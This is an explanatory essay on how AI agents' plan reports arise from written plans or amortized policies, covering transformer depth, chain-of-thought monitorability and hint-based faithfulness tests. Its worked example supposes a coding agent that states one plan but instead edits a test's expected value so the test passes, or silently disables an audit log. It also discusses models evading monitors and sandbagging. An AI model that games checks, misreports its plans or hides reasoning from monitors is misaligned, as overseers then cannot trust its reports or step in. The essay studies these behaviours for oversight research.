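# Written Plans and Amortized Policies as Sources of Plan Reports from AI Systems

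## Plan reports and the two ways an agent can choose its actions

A plan report is a statement in which an AI system tells someone overseeing it what it intends to do and why. A plan is a representation of future steps toward a goal that influences which action the system takes now. This definition excludes a list of steps that has no effect on behavior, as well as a habit that produces the right action without representing any later one. Overseers want plan reports because a person who learns of a harmful step beforehand can still prevent it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) describes people relying more and more on AI systems' own reports when they decide whether to accept results, investigate failures or intervene.

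How hard it is to get a plan report depends on how the system picks its actions. Some AI agents write out their steps in ordinary language before they act, so a report might only need to repeat them. Others go straight from situation to action and may have no written steps to repeat.

### What an agent consists of

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A forward pass is one run of this network, from the input to the next token. The model's input is a limited stretch of text called the context window, and nothing carries over from one session to the next. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such models stateless in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).

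A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to produce a long stretch of text, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) prints two answers to a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified it line by line, even claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and settled on a coffee bean. Because the reasoning model wrote its candidates before its answer, they could have influenced that answer, which is impossible for a justification written afterward.

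*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the arrangement as a formula:

p(a | x) = Σ p(a | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over z

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning text and a is the answer. The model first samples some reasoning, then samples an answer given the question and that reasoning. The equation doesn't specify how much the reasoning affects the answer. It holds even if p(a | x, z) is the same for every z, in which case the reasoning has no effect.

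The scaffold is the ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and stores its notes. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that use tools. The model generates text until it emits a function call, such as a shell command. The scaffold intercepts the call, runs the command and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues generating text. The model is stateless, so any continuity an agent has comes from the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent's behavior as the joint product of the model's parameters and the scaffold.

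Agent memory is stored material that outlasts a single context window. Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds: instruction files that people leave in a project, records the agent leaves behind (patches, intermediate results, tool outputs), and outside documentation. A file on disk has no effect by itself. In one of their tests, the coding agent Claude Code obeyed a rule about JavaScript headers in all four runs when the rule was in a file with the name the software looks for, and in none of four runs when the file had another name.

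A written plan is a set of steps in text that the system produces for its own use, in a chain of thought, a scratchpad, a task list or a memory file. A chain of thought is lost when the scaffold clears the context, while a file remains but matters again only if the scaffold loads it. The operative plan is the plan that determines the system's actions, whether or not it is written down. A plan report is true if it describes the operative plan, so quoting the written plan is a good shortcut only when the two plans match.

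### Planning on the spot and planning in advance

In explicit planning, an agent generates possible courses of action at the time of decision, scores them and takes the best. A chess program that searches ahead does this at every move. An amortized policy is a learned mapping from situation to action. Training does the work of planning in advance, so the agent does not repeat it at each decision.

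The AI researcher Beren Millidge drew this line under the names direct and amortized optimization. In a simplified notation, direct optimization starts from the present situation s and searches for the action a with the highest score U(s, a). A new situation means a new search. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, stresses that the planner constructs its tree of possible moves "on the fly", during the decision about a single move. Amortized optimization starts instead from a data set of situations s, each paired with a good solution b. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until the average loss L(b, f(s; φ)) over the data set is as small as possible. From then on, acting means computing f(s; φ) once. (In reinforcement learning nobody has the solutions in advance, so rewards steer the updates to f.)

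The important difference for plan reports is that only a direct optimizer has the rejected alternatives and their scores available when it acts. An amortized policy computes an action without going through them, even when developers have trained it to imitate a planner that did.

The term "amortized" came to AI safety from statistics and cognitive science, where "amortized inference" means spreading the work of a computation over many later uses. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe doing computation upfront so that later queries can be answered quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrast this with "memoryless" algorithms, which work through every query from scratch, even a repeated one. They illustrate amortization with a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, in which most people struggle to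 see the dog the first time but recognize it instantly afterward.

Gershman and Goodman also looked for such reuse in an experiment. They showed 146 people a chain of command in which an enemy was bribing officers, and asked how likely a given officer was to defect, given what others had done. One of the questions was a component of a harder one. The answer to the component predicted the answer to the harder question only among people who met the component first, with a modest correlation of 0.28. In a second experiment with timed answers, people were quicker when they had the component to reuse. Gershman and Goodman describe a store of earlier answers, which is a little different from Millidge's learned function, but both save time by skipping the working.

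Amortization can reduce computation by many orders of magnitude for some problems, according to a tutorial by Amos (2022), but amortized policies are less general. Millidge gives the example of a searching chess program, which needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power to play arbitrarily well. An amortized player would have to see millions of games, and would be reliable only in positions reasonably like those. Practical systems mix the two. The Go program AlphaGo used learned networks to suggest promising moves and estimate their value, and then searched from there. According to Millidge, people also mix them, acting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and worth the effort. One follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which fits the mixed cases better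 than two separate categories do.

Language models are one of the mixed cases. A forward pass is amortized computation, a learned mapping from a text to the next token. But later passes take the tokens from earlier passes as input, and Millidge regards chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization on top of the amortized network. Millidge doubted that a single forward pass could also contain a search, but several commenters on the post thought it quite possible.

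Explicit planning differs from written planning. A Go program's search tree is a fully explicit form of planning, but it contains no sentences. The program can easily print its best line of play to report what it plans to do, but the only reason it can give for that choice is a numerical score. A language model can write a reasonable list of steps by rote, without comparing any alternatives.

### Why a plan is harder to report than a fact

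The best-known form of the problem of getting true reports out of a model concerns facts about the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, together with a planning algorithm that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has the information that the footage is misleading, and the problem is to get it to report this. Difficult as that is, whether someone has tampered with a camera is a fact about a camera. A technician can go and look, and compare the model's answer with what is there. (The contrast is one of degree. The worrying cases are those in which the footage looks fine and nobody sends the technician.)

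A technician can't check a reported plan against a separate object, because the plan, if it exists, is inside the system that makes the report or in that system's notes. There may also be no single right answer to compare the report with. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that different beliefs attributed to a system predict its behavior equally well, with no ground truth about which it really has.

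*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and causal, meaning that the system makes the claim because the claim is true. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can be right about its next step just by knowing what programmers usually do. If it has learned from its training text that they usually run the tests after an edit, it will answer "run the tests" when asked for its next step, and will often be right, whatever is going on inside it. But its report will be wrong in unusual cases, which are the ones an overseer wanted it for.

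An overseer can check a report about past actions against the execution record, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* mentions a benchmark that does so. A report about future actions is harder to check because no record exists yet. The overseer can wait for the agent to act, but by then it is too late to intervene. Waiting also reveals only the agent's steps and not its reasons, because two agents can open the same file for different reasons.

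Lastly, reporting a plan may interfere with carrying it out. A truthful answer about a camera need not put the system at a disadvantage. But if the system truthfully reports a step that the overseer would forbid, the overseer can block it, so a system with such a step in its plan has a reason to answer falsely. This difference between the two kinds of report does not depend on today's systems having such plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related point about safety tests that ask a model how it would behave in a described scenario. These tests rely on the separate assumptions that the model can report accurately on its own behavior and that it tends to do so.

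### Four costs and a thesis

The price of a plan report has four parts, and a method that lowers one of them may leave the others where they were.

Producing a plan report takes effort, because someone or something has to turn whatever determines the system's actions into a statement that a person can read. If the plan the system follows exists only as activity inside a neural network, someone has to find and translate it, or train the system to do so.

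Finding out whether an agent's statement about its plan is true takes effort. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents keep structured records of their reasoning, but acknowledges that the agent fills in the fields and may do so with after-the-fact rationalization or plausible filler. As a partial remedy, it suggests checking whether agents that say they intend to rule out a fault in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, then run any DNS checks. This catches agents that don't do what they said they would, but it is much less effective at showing whether the reasons they gave were their real ones.

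Developers may also have to give up some performance to get the report. Written reasoning takes extra computation each time the system runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of a larger loss, in which developers might choose to use an earlier version of a model because its reasoning became harder to monitor as training went on. But written reasoning can also improve performance, and when it helps enough, the text is a by-product of doing the task well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold for generating and comparing lines of reasoning raised a model's success at Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

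The incentive cost covers what the system could gain from a false report and what it takes to remove or outweigh that gain. It depends largely on training. Korbak and colleagues note that when developers merely prompt an ordinary model to think out loud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

The thesis to test is that a written plan removes most of the difficulty of producing a plan report, because the report can quote it. An amortized policy leaves no text to copy, so the report has to come from somewhere else, though the network may still contain something that deserves the name of a plan. The thesis doesn't address the other three difficulties: a quoted plan may be hard to verify, writing it down may reduce performance, and the system may have a motive to write one plan and follow another.

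### One repair, two builds

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to repair a failing test. The test expects an invoice total of 107.10, and the program returns 107.09. The company has built two versions of the agent around the same language model. This setup is realistic. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) treats planning, memory, tool use, structured reasoning and reflection as five scaffold components that an experimenter can switch on or off separately, giving 32 possible configurations. Commercial products offer a similar choice. In Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, agent mode starts implementing immediately, while plan mode restricts the agent to reading and has it produce a plan for review.

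The first build writes its steps before it touches anything, and saves them to a file:

1. Run the failing test alone and read the error.
2. Find where the program rounds the invoice total.
3. Move the rounding so that it happens after the tax.
4. Run the whole test suite, since other code calls the same function.

The second build has planning switched off. Written reasoning is off too, because a reasoning model writes something before it acts, which would defeat the purpose. The build receives the instruction and the error message and outputs one command, then another.

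Both agents have now run the test and found the rounding code. A supervisor asks each of them what it will do next.

For the first build, the answer is line 3 of the file, which the scaffold could print without calling the model. The plan covers reasons less well, since only line 4 includes one. How many reasons a written plan contains depends on its format, and some formats require more explanation. A sample in Anthropic's *Plan mode* has headings for the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the proof that the work succeeded.

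An agent can easily report a written plan, but it may not follow that plan. Suppose the agent reports line 3, then opens the test file and changes the expected total to 107.09, and the test passes. The report copied the written plan exactly but was false about what the agent was about to do. Product safeguards help before editing begins. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, plan mode in Claude Code normally blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. Approval ends plan mode and editing begins, but the edits may still depart from the approved plan.

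The second build has the instruction, the error message, the contents of the files it has opened and a list of the commands it has run. From these it can give a good account of what it has done, but none of them states what it will do next. When the supervisor asks, the model generates an answer from its context, much as it would have generated the next command. The answer may well be correct, because the same network produces both answer and command. But it is a new computation, not a readout of an existing one. Before the question, the next step may have existed only as a tendency to emit one command over another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* made the general point that asking an AI whether it is planning harm misses all "the thoughts it does not think".

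Asking can also affect what the agent does, because its answer goes into the context window and becomes input to later forward passes. The agent may then move the rounding partly because it has just written that it would. A supervisor who asks before every step in effect turns the second build into the first.

For a repair this small, the second build is probably more common, at least as far as a formal plan goes. xAI's *Plan Mode* advises users to skip planning for "obvious bug fixes" and to keep it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that whether a written plan exists depends on how difficult the task looked at the start, and the edit to the expected total would have taken one line.

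## Why a reasoning model's plan tends to appear in its text

In the invoice example, the coding agent had a written plan only because the company had switched planning on. Either build could have done such a short repair. Longer tasks leave less choice about whether to write a plan, because a language model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. If working out the next action takes more steps, the model has to store intermediate results, and most current models can build on those results only by writing them down.

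### Text as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token in the context window has its own column of numbers, called activations, running up through the stack. At every layer, an operation called attention brings information into each column from the columns of earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up to later layers and forward to later tokens but never back down, so layer 5 can't use a result produced at layer 30.

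Information can return from the model's top layer to its bottom layer only through the output. The token the model chooses at the top enters at the bottom on the next forward pass. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory, which holds intermediate results that the model can read and use in further reasoning.

A transformer can carry information forward in its activations as well as its text, since later token positions can look up the activations of earlier ones. But an activation from layer 30 is available only to the layers above it, which leaves fewer layers to compute with it. A written token is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Writing a token loses detail, though, because it reduces thousands of numbers at the top layer to one choice from a fixed vocabulary.

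### What written steps make possible

Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf. A model receives a list of swaps and has to give the final order. It can write the order after each swap:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap positions 1 and 2: B A C D E
- Swap positions 2 and 5: B E C D A
- Swap positions 1 and 3: C E B D A
- Swap positions 3 and 4: C E D B A

Each line requires only the previous line and one instruction, so the work per line stays about the same however long the list is.

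Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can do this for any finite-state automaton. An automaton of this kind has a fixed set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time, changing state by a rule:

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the i-th input symbol, qᵢ is the state after reading it, and δ is the rule. The bookshelf has 120 states, one for each order of the books. In the proof, the transformer writes each state as one token. It reads qᵢ₋₁ from the token it has just written, uses attention to fetch σᵢ from the input, and applies δ. For an input of n symbols, it writes n + 1 tokens, and the last one gives the answer.

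Without written steps, the same transformer has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length, using a reasonable number of gates that can count. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that tracking five objects through a list of reorderings is widely conjectured to lie outside that class. If so, no transformer can answer the bookshelf question directly for lists of every length.

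A long list does not always require long reasoning. To tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, a network needs only the number of flips, and it can count them all at once. The book swaps are different because their order matters.

Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can compute:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
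|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite-state tracking, including the bookshelf |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. The limits on transformers that write no intermediate text hold regardless of training, though what they imply about particular problems depends on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

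The second row of the table implies that, under these theorems, a four-line plan gives a model almost no extra computing power on a long task. The extra power comes from text that grows with the task, such as notes that an agent updates after every step. So the model may need its running notes rather than its opening plan, and a supervisor who reads only the plan could miss them.

Running notes can also be hard to follow. To prove the result in the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, by writing only what changed at each step. The transformer recovers the machine's current memory by looking up the most recent change at each location. A person reading such a record would have to reconstruct the memory the same way.

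### How far a model can get without writing

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but real tasks have finite inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines what a fixed number of layers can do with inputs of limited length, and its results weaken the case that models have to write out their reasoning.

A network can solve the bookshelf problem in fewer steps by combining swaps, because two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement. It can combine eight swaps into four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer needs about four layers per round, and that d layers are enough for lists of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) symbols. By this formula, 32 layers can handle about 55 swaps, and 80 layers can handle about 220,000.

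To test whether transformers learn such shortcuts in training, they trained small ones on 100 million sequences of a similar reordering task and recorded the longest sequence on which models of each depth reached 95% accuracy. Each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure. Their fitted line runs from about 23 reorderings at 6 layers to about 310 at 24 layers. Increasing the width helped much less, with each doubling adding only about seven reorderings.

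A large model that has learned the shortcut therefore doesn't need to write anything to solve a bookshelf puzzle of ordinary size. But it may well not have learned it, since these small networks were trained on nothing else. The shortcut also works only if steps can be combined before knowing where they start, which many tasks don't allow. In debugging, for example, the second check usually depends on what the first one found.

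Planning in general seems to lack such a shortcut. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. An ordinary computer can solve these problems in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size cannot. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much in a single forward pass. This applies to the hardest cases, and many everyday plans are much easier.

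### Measuring the depth between readable tokens

Counting layers is a crude way to compare how much reasoning different models can do without writing text, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring "opaque serial depth" instead, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that has no readable intermediate step.

This measure of depth treats a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counts how many must run one after another. Operations that can run at the same time count once. One small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds the four products in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function again, for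 a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies and adds in the same way, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

Formally, the depth of a function f is the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The opaque serial depth of a system is the largest such value for any stretch of computation between readable points. Nobody can search every possible circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the circuits that the networks already form. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Its bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂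 T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

The depth of 11,662 counts single arithmetic operations, so it does not mean thousands of steps of reasoning in any human sense. Writing a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens lets the same model run 1,000 passes in sequence, and each pass can build on the token before.

The opaque serial depth measure also applies to an agent's notes. Readable memory files don't change the depth. If an agent instead saved raw activations and added to them from one session to the next, Brown-Cohen and colleagues could not use the network's size and the length of its text to set an upper limit on the depth.

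A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures it for a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a point in a model's computation as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its developers have not added outputs that lack human-understandable meanings, and they have not changed the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data. Under this rule, a token from an ordinary chain of thought is readable, but a blend of several tokens, added together as numbers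 and fed back into the model, is not.

Developers can apply this rule before training a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But later training can't change the result, so Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it illegible in practice. Their measure bounds how much a model can work out between written tokens, but doesn't show that a person would understand them.

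By this measure, the depth of models with published weights has grown slowly in recent years, roughly in line with the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. The limit could rise quickly if developers adopted designs that feed activations back into the network without turning them into text.

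### Needing to write and tending to write

A model may write its plan because it can't do the task otherwise, or out of habit. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. The text can look the same in both cases, but the grounds for trusting a plan report are very different.

An agent moving a billing system to a new database has to order its changes according to which parts of the program use which tables, and each discovery alters what comes next. If this takes more sequential reasoning than a forward pass allows, the agent has to write down some intermediate results. If it stopped writing them, it would lose the ability to choose the right next step. Training that rewards success therefore encourages the agent to keep this information in the text, even if something else in training discourages it.

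The invoice repair is different because a capable model can probably find and move one rounding operation with little or no written reasoning. If it writes a plan, it does so from habit. It could leave out part of the plan and still make the repair, so even a weak pressure could change the habit. Korbak and colleagues mention a penalty on the length of the reasoning, and the possibility that a model realizes its thoughts are being monitored. A plan report copied from habitual text may be true today but could stop being true after the next round of training, because the task doesn't require an accurate written plan.

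Korbak and colleagues argue that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property. The first claim is the argument from necessity, which follows from how transformers work. The second is an empirical claim, because Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't require the symbols for the states to mean anything to a person. We can expect readable text because models first learn to predict human writing, and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

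Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to hide their behavior from a monitor when they need a chain of thought to do a task well, according to a summary by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

Even when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning, the text may leave out the part of the plan that the overseer needs. In the database example, the agent must keep track of which tables it has moved, but if it also intends to switch off an audit log along the way, it may not need to write that down to remember it. Motives are often short enough to hold and act on without a long chain of computation, as with "make the test pass by any means." The argument from necessity is therefore stronger for reports of what an agent will do than for reports of why.

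Some harmful actions are easy too. An agent could decide to change the expected total in the invoice test without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require extended reasoning, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more reasoning in their activations.

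### How much a reader can learn from the text

The theory explains why the chain of thought should contain useful information, but only experiments can show how much of it a reader can extract. The largest set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. Monitorability is how well a reader can identify a given property of a system's behavior from its reasoning or actions. In these tests the reader, called a monitor, is another language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds, run in 24 environments.

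In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated to get a passing grade.

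The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which an agent cheated and clears 80% of the honest ones. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from doing well by always giving the same answer. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

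OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors also benefited more from extra reasoning time when they could read the chain of thought. This is good evidence that the text contains information that actions do not reveal. But the results varied by subject, and scores were very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

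Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the working-memory account, because a larger network can do more between tokens. OpenAI calls the extra cost of using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The exact size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well.

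In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that two runs are a small sample and that much more training could have a different effect.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later removed one apparent exception, a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. An intervention test compares 30 runs of a problem with the intervention and 30 without it. Even when the intervention has no effect, chance often produces a difference, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect a nonexistent influence. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to compute the score. After about step 600, too few problems showed a real effect to justify reporting any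 score.

A text can omit some steps and still score high. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing out 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not completely faithful, meaning that it leaves out part of the computation behind the answer, but a monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow it. Similarly, a supervisor who knows programming can fill in the routine steps of a coding agent's plan. An unusual motive is harder to fill in, because the supervisor has no reason to guess it.

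These scores don't show how much of the useful text the models needed to write and how much they wrote out of habit. Korbak and colleagues made the same point about earlier successes of monitoring. A model can often use a hint without mentioning it, so a good score on a test with hints may reflect a habit that later training could remove. The tests measure whether the monitor can identify a property from the reasoning, but not how long before the action it could have done so.

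OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. According to OpenAI, the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user but revealed more in the reasoning before them. For plan reports, this favors reading the agent's working text over relying on what it tells the supervisor.

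These results are weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts further decline as models grow more intelligent. The distinction between needing to write and tending to write may still hold for Astra. OpenAI found no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of it evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

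## What written reasoning leaves out

OpenAI's tests measured how much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought. But for a plan report that quotes this text to be accurate, the text must also match the operative plan. In the invoice repair, that match can fail in three ways.

In an omission, the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the agent's action. Suppose the invoice program contains a comment with instructions for developers to leave the rounding alone. The agent reads it, edits the test instead, and never mentions the comment. In a rationalization, the agent makes its choice first and finds reasons afterward. It has already settled on editing the test when it starts to write, and it then argues that 107.10 must be a typing error. In disuse, the written reasoning supports one action but the agent takes another, as when the first build planned to move the rounding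 and then edited the test.

When written reasoning omits or rationalizes the system's reasons, a report based on it can still identify the next step correctly while misstating the reason for it. When the system doesn't use its written reasoning, the report gets the step itself wrong, which is worse for a supervisor who wants to stop a harmful step.

### Planted hints

Nobody has a list of the real influences on a model's answer, so researchers add a known influence, as OpenAI did in its intervention tests. If a hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could give convincing but misleading explanations for answers biased by such hints. That year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself and found that larger models sometimes ignored it.

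Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint method to reasoning models in April 2025. They used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (broad exam knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), with six kinds of hint. The LessWrong post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reproduces them:

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user suggests option X |
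| Earlier answer | A scripted earlier turn in which the model chose X |
| Visual pattern | A black square beside the chosen option in ten worked examples, then beside X |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question that lists X as the answer |
| Grading code | A function that accepts only X |
| Unauthorized access | A message that the model has broken into a system, which gives the answer as X |

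A chain of thought passed if it mentioned the hint and relied on it. Models also change their answers by chance, so Chen and colleagues corrected for this, assuming these changes fall evenly across the options.

They reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with published weights, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 39% of the cases where it had used it. This rate can depend heavily on the kind of hint. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 ranged from 60% for a hint that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion to zero for one that imitated reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task). METR also found that small changes in how it presented a hint could shift these rates.

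Later tests have found higher rates than the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, perhaps because its hints were more explicit, its judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* also found a higher rate, but it fell to near 39% when the older model Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the judge. Even at 74.8%, about one in four answers influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it.

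All thirty models in the replication still followed wrong hints some of the time, although Anthropic had reported that hint tests no longer worked on its newer models because they had stopped using the hints. All thirty also acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the difference to 19 points. One possible explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to mention it to reach the hinted answer. If so, models will most often omit influences that are consistent with the rest of their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints often and rarely acknowledged them, though only summaries of their reasoning are available.

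A chain of thought can be useful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many such texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out. They sampled small language models repeatedly. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For the visual and metadata hints, extra samples made little difference. These results are of limited help to a supervisor, who normally has only one chain of thought to read. More usefully, Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning, which in turn changes the answer. In that case, the text can help produce the action but omit the reason for it.

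### Hints that take work to use

METR objected that the hints were too easy. A model can process "the answer is (A)" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. By the argument from necessity, such omissions are weak evidence about plans that a model can't form without writing.

To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then supplied 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, inside what looked like a record of a software change. METR also measured how often each model could work out each clue without written reasoning. The three kinds of hint it had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

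For clues that required written reasoning, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model read the reasoning without being told whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

These figures are impressive, but METR's standard of faithfulness was looser than Anthropic's. A text passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false account of where the steps came from. In METR's example, a model claims it learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then does the multiplication correctly. A supervisor reading this would know what the model had computed, but not why. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

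The database migration from the previous section is the kind of task METR had in mind, and METR's results give good grounds for expecting the order of the changes to appear in the text. The invoice repair is closer to the easy hints, because deciding to edit the expected total takes about as little reasoning as reading "the answer is (A)". METR expects the text to be unreliable for simple behavior, such as letting a job applicant's protected characteristics affect a review of their resume.

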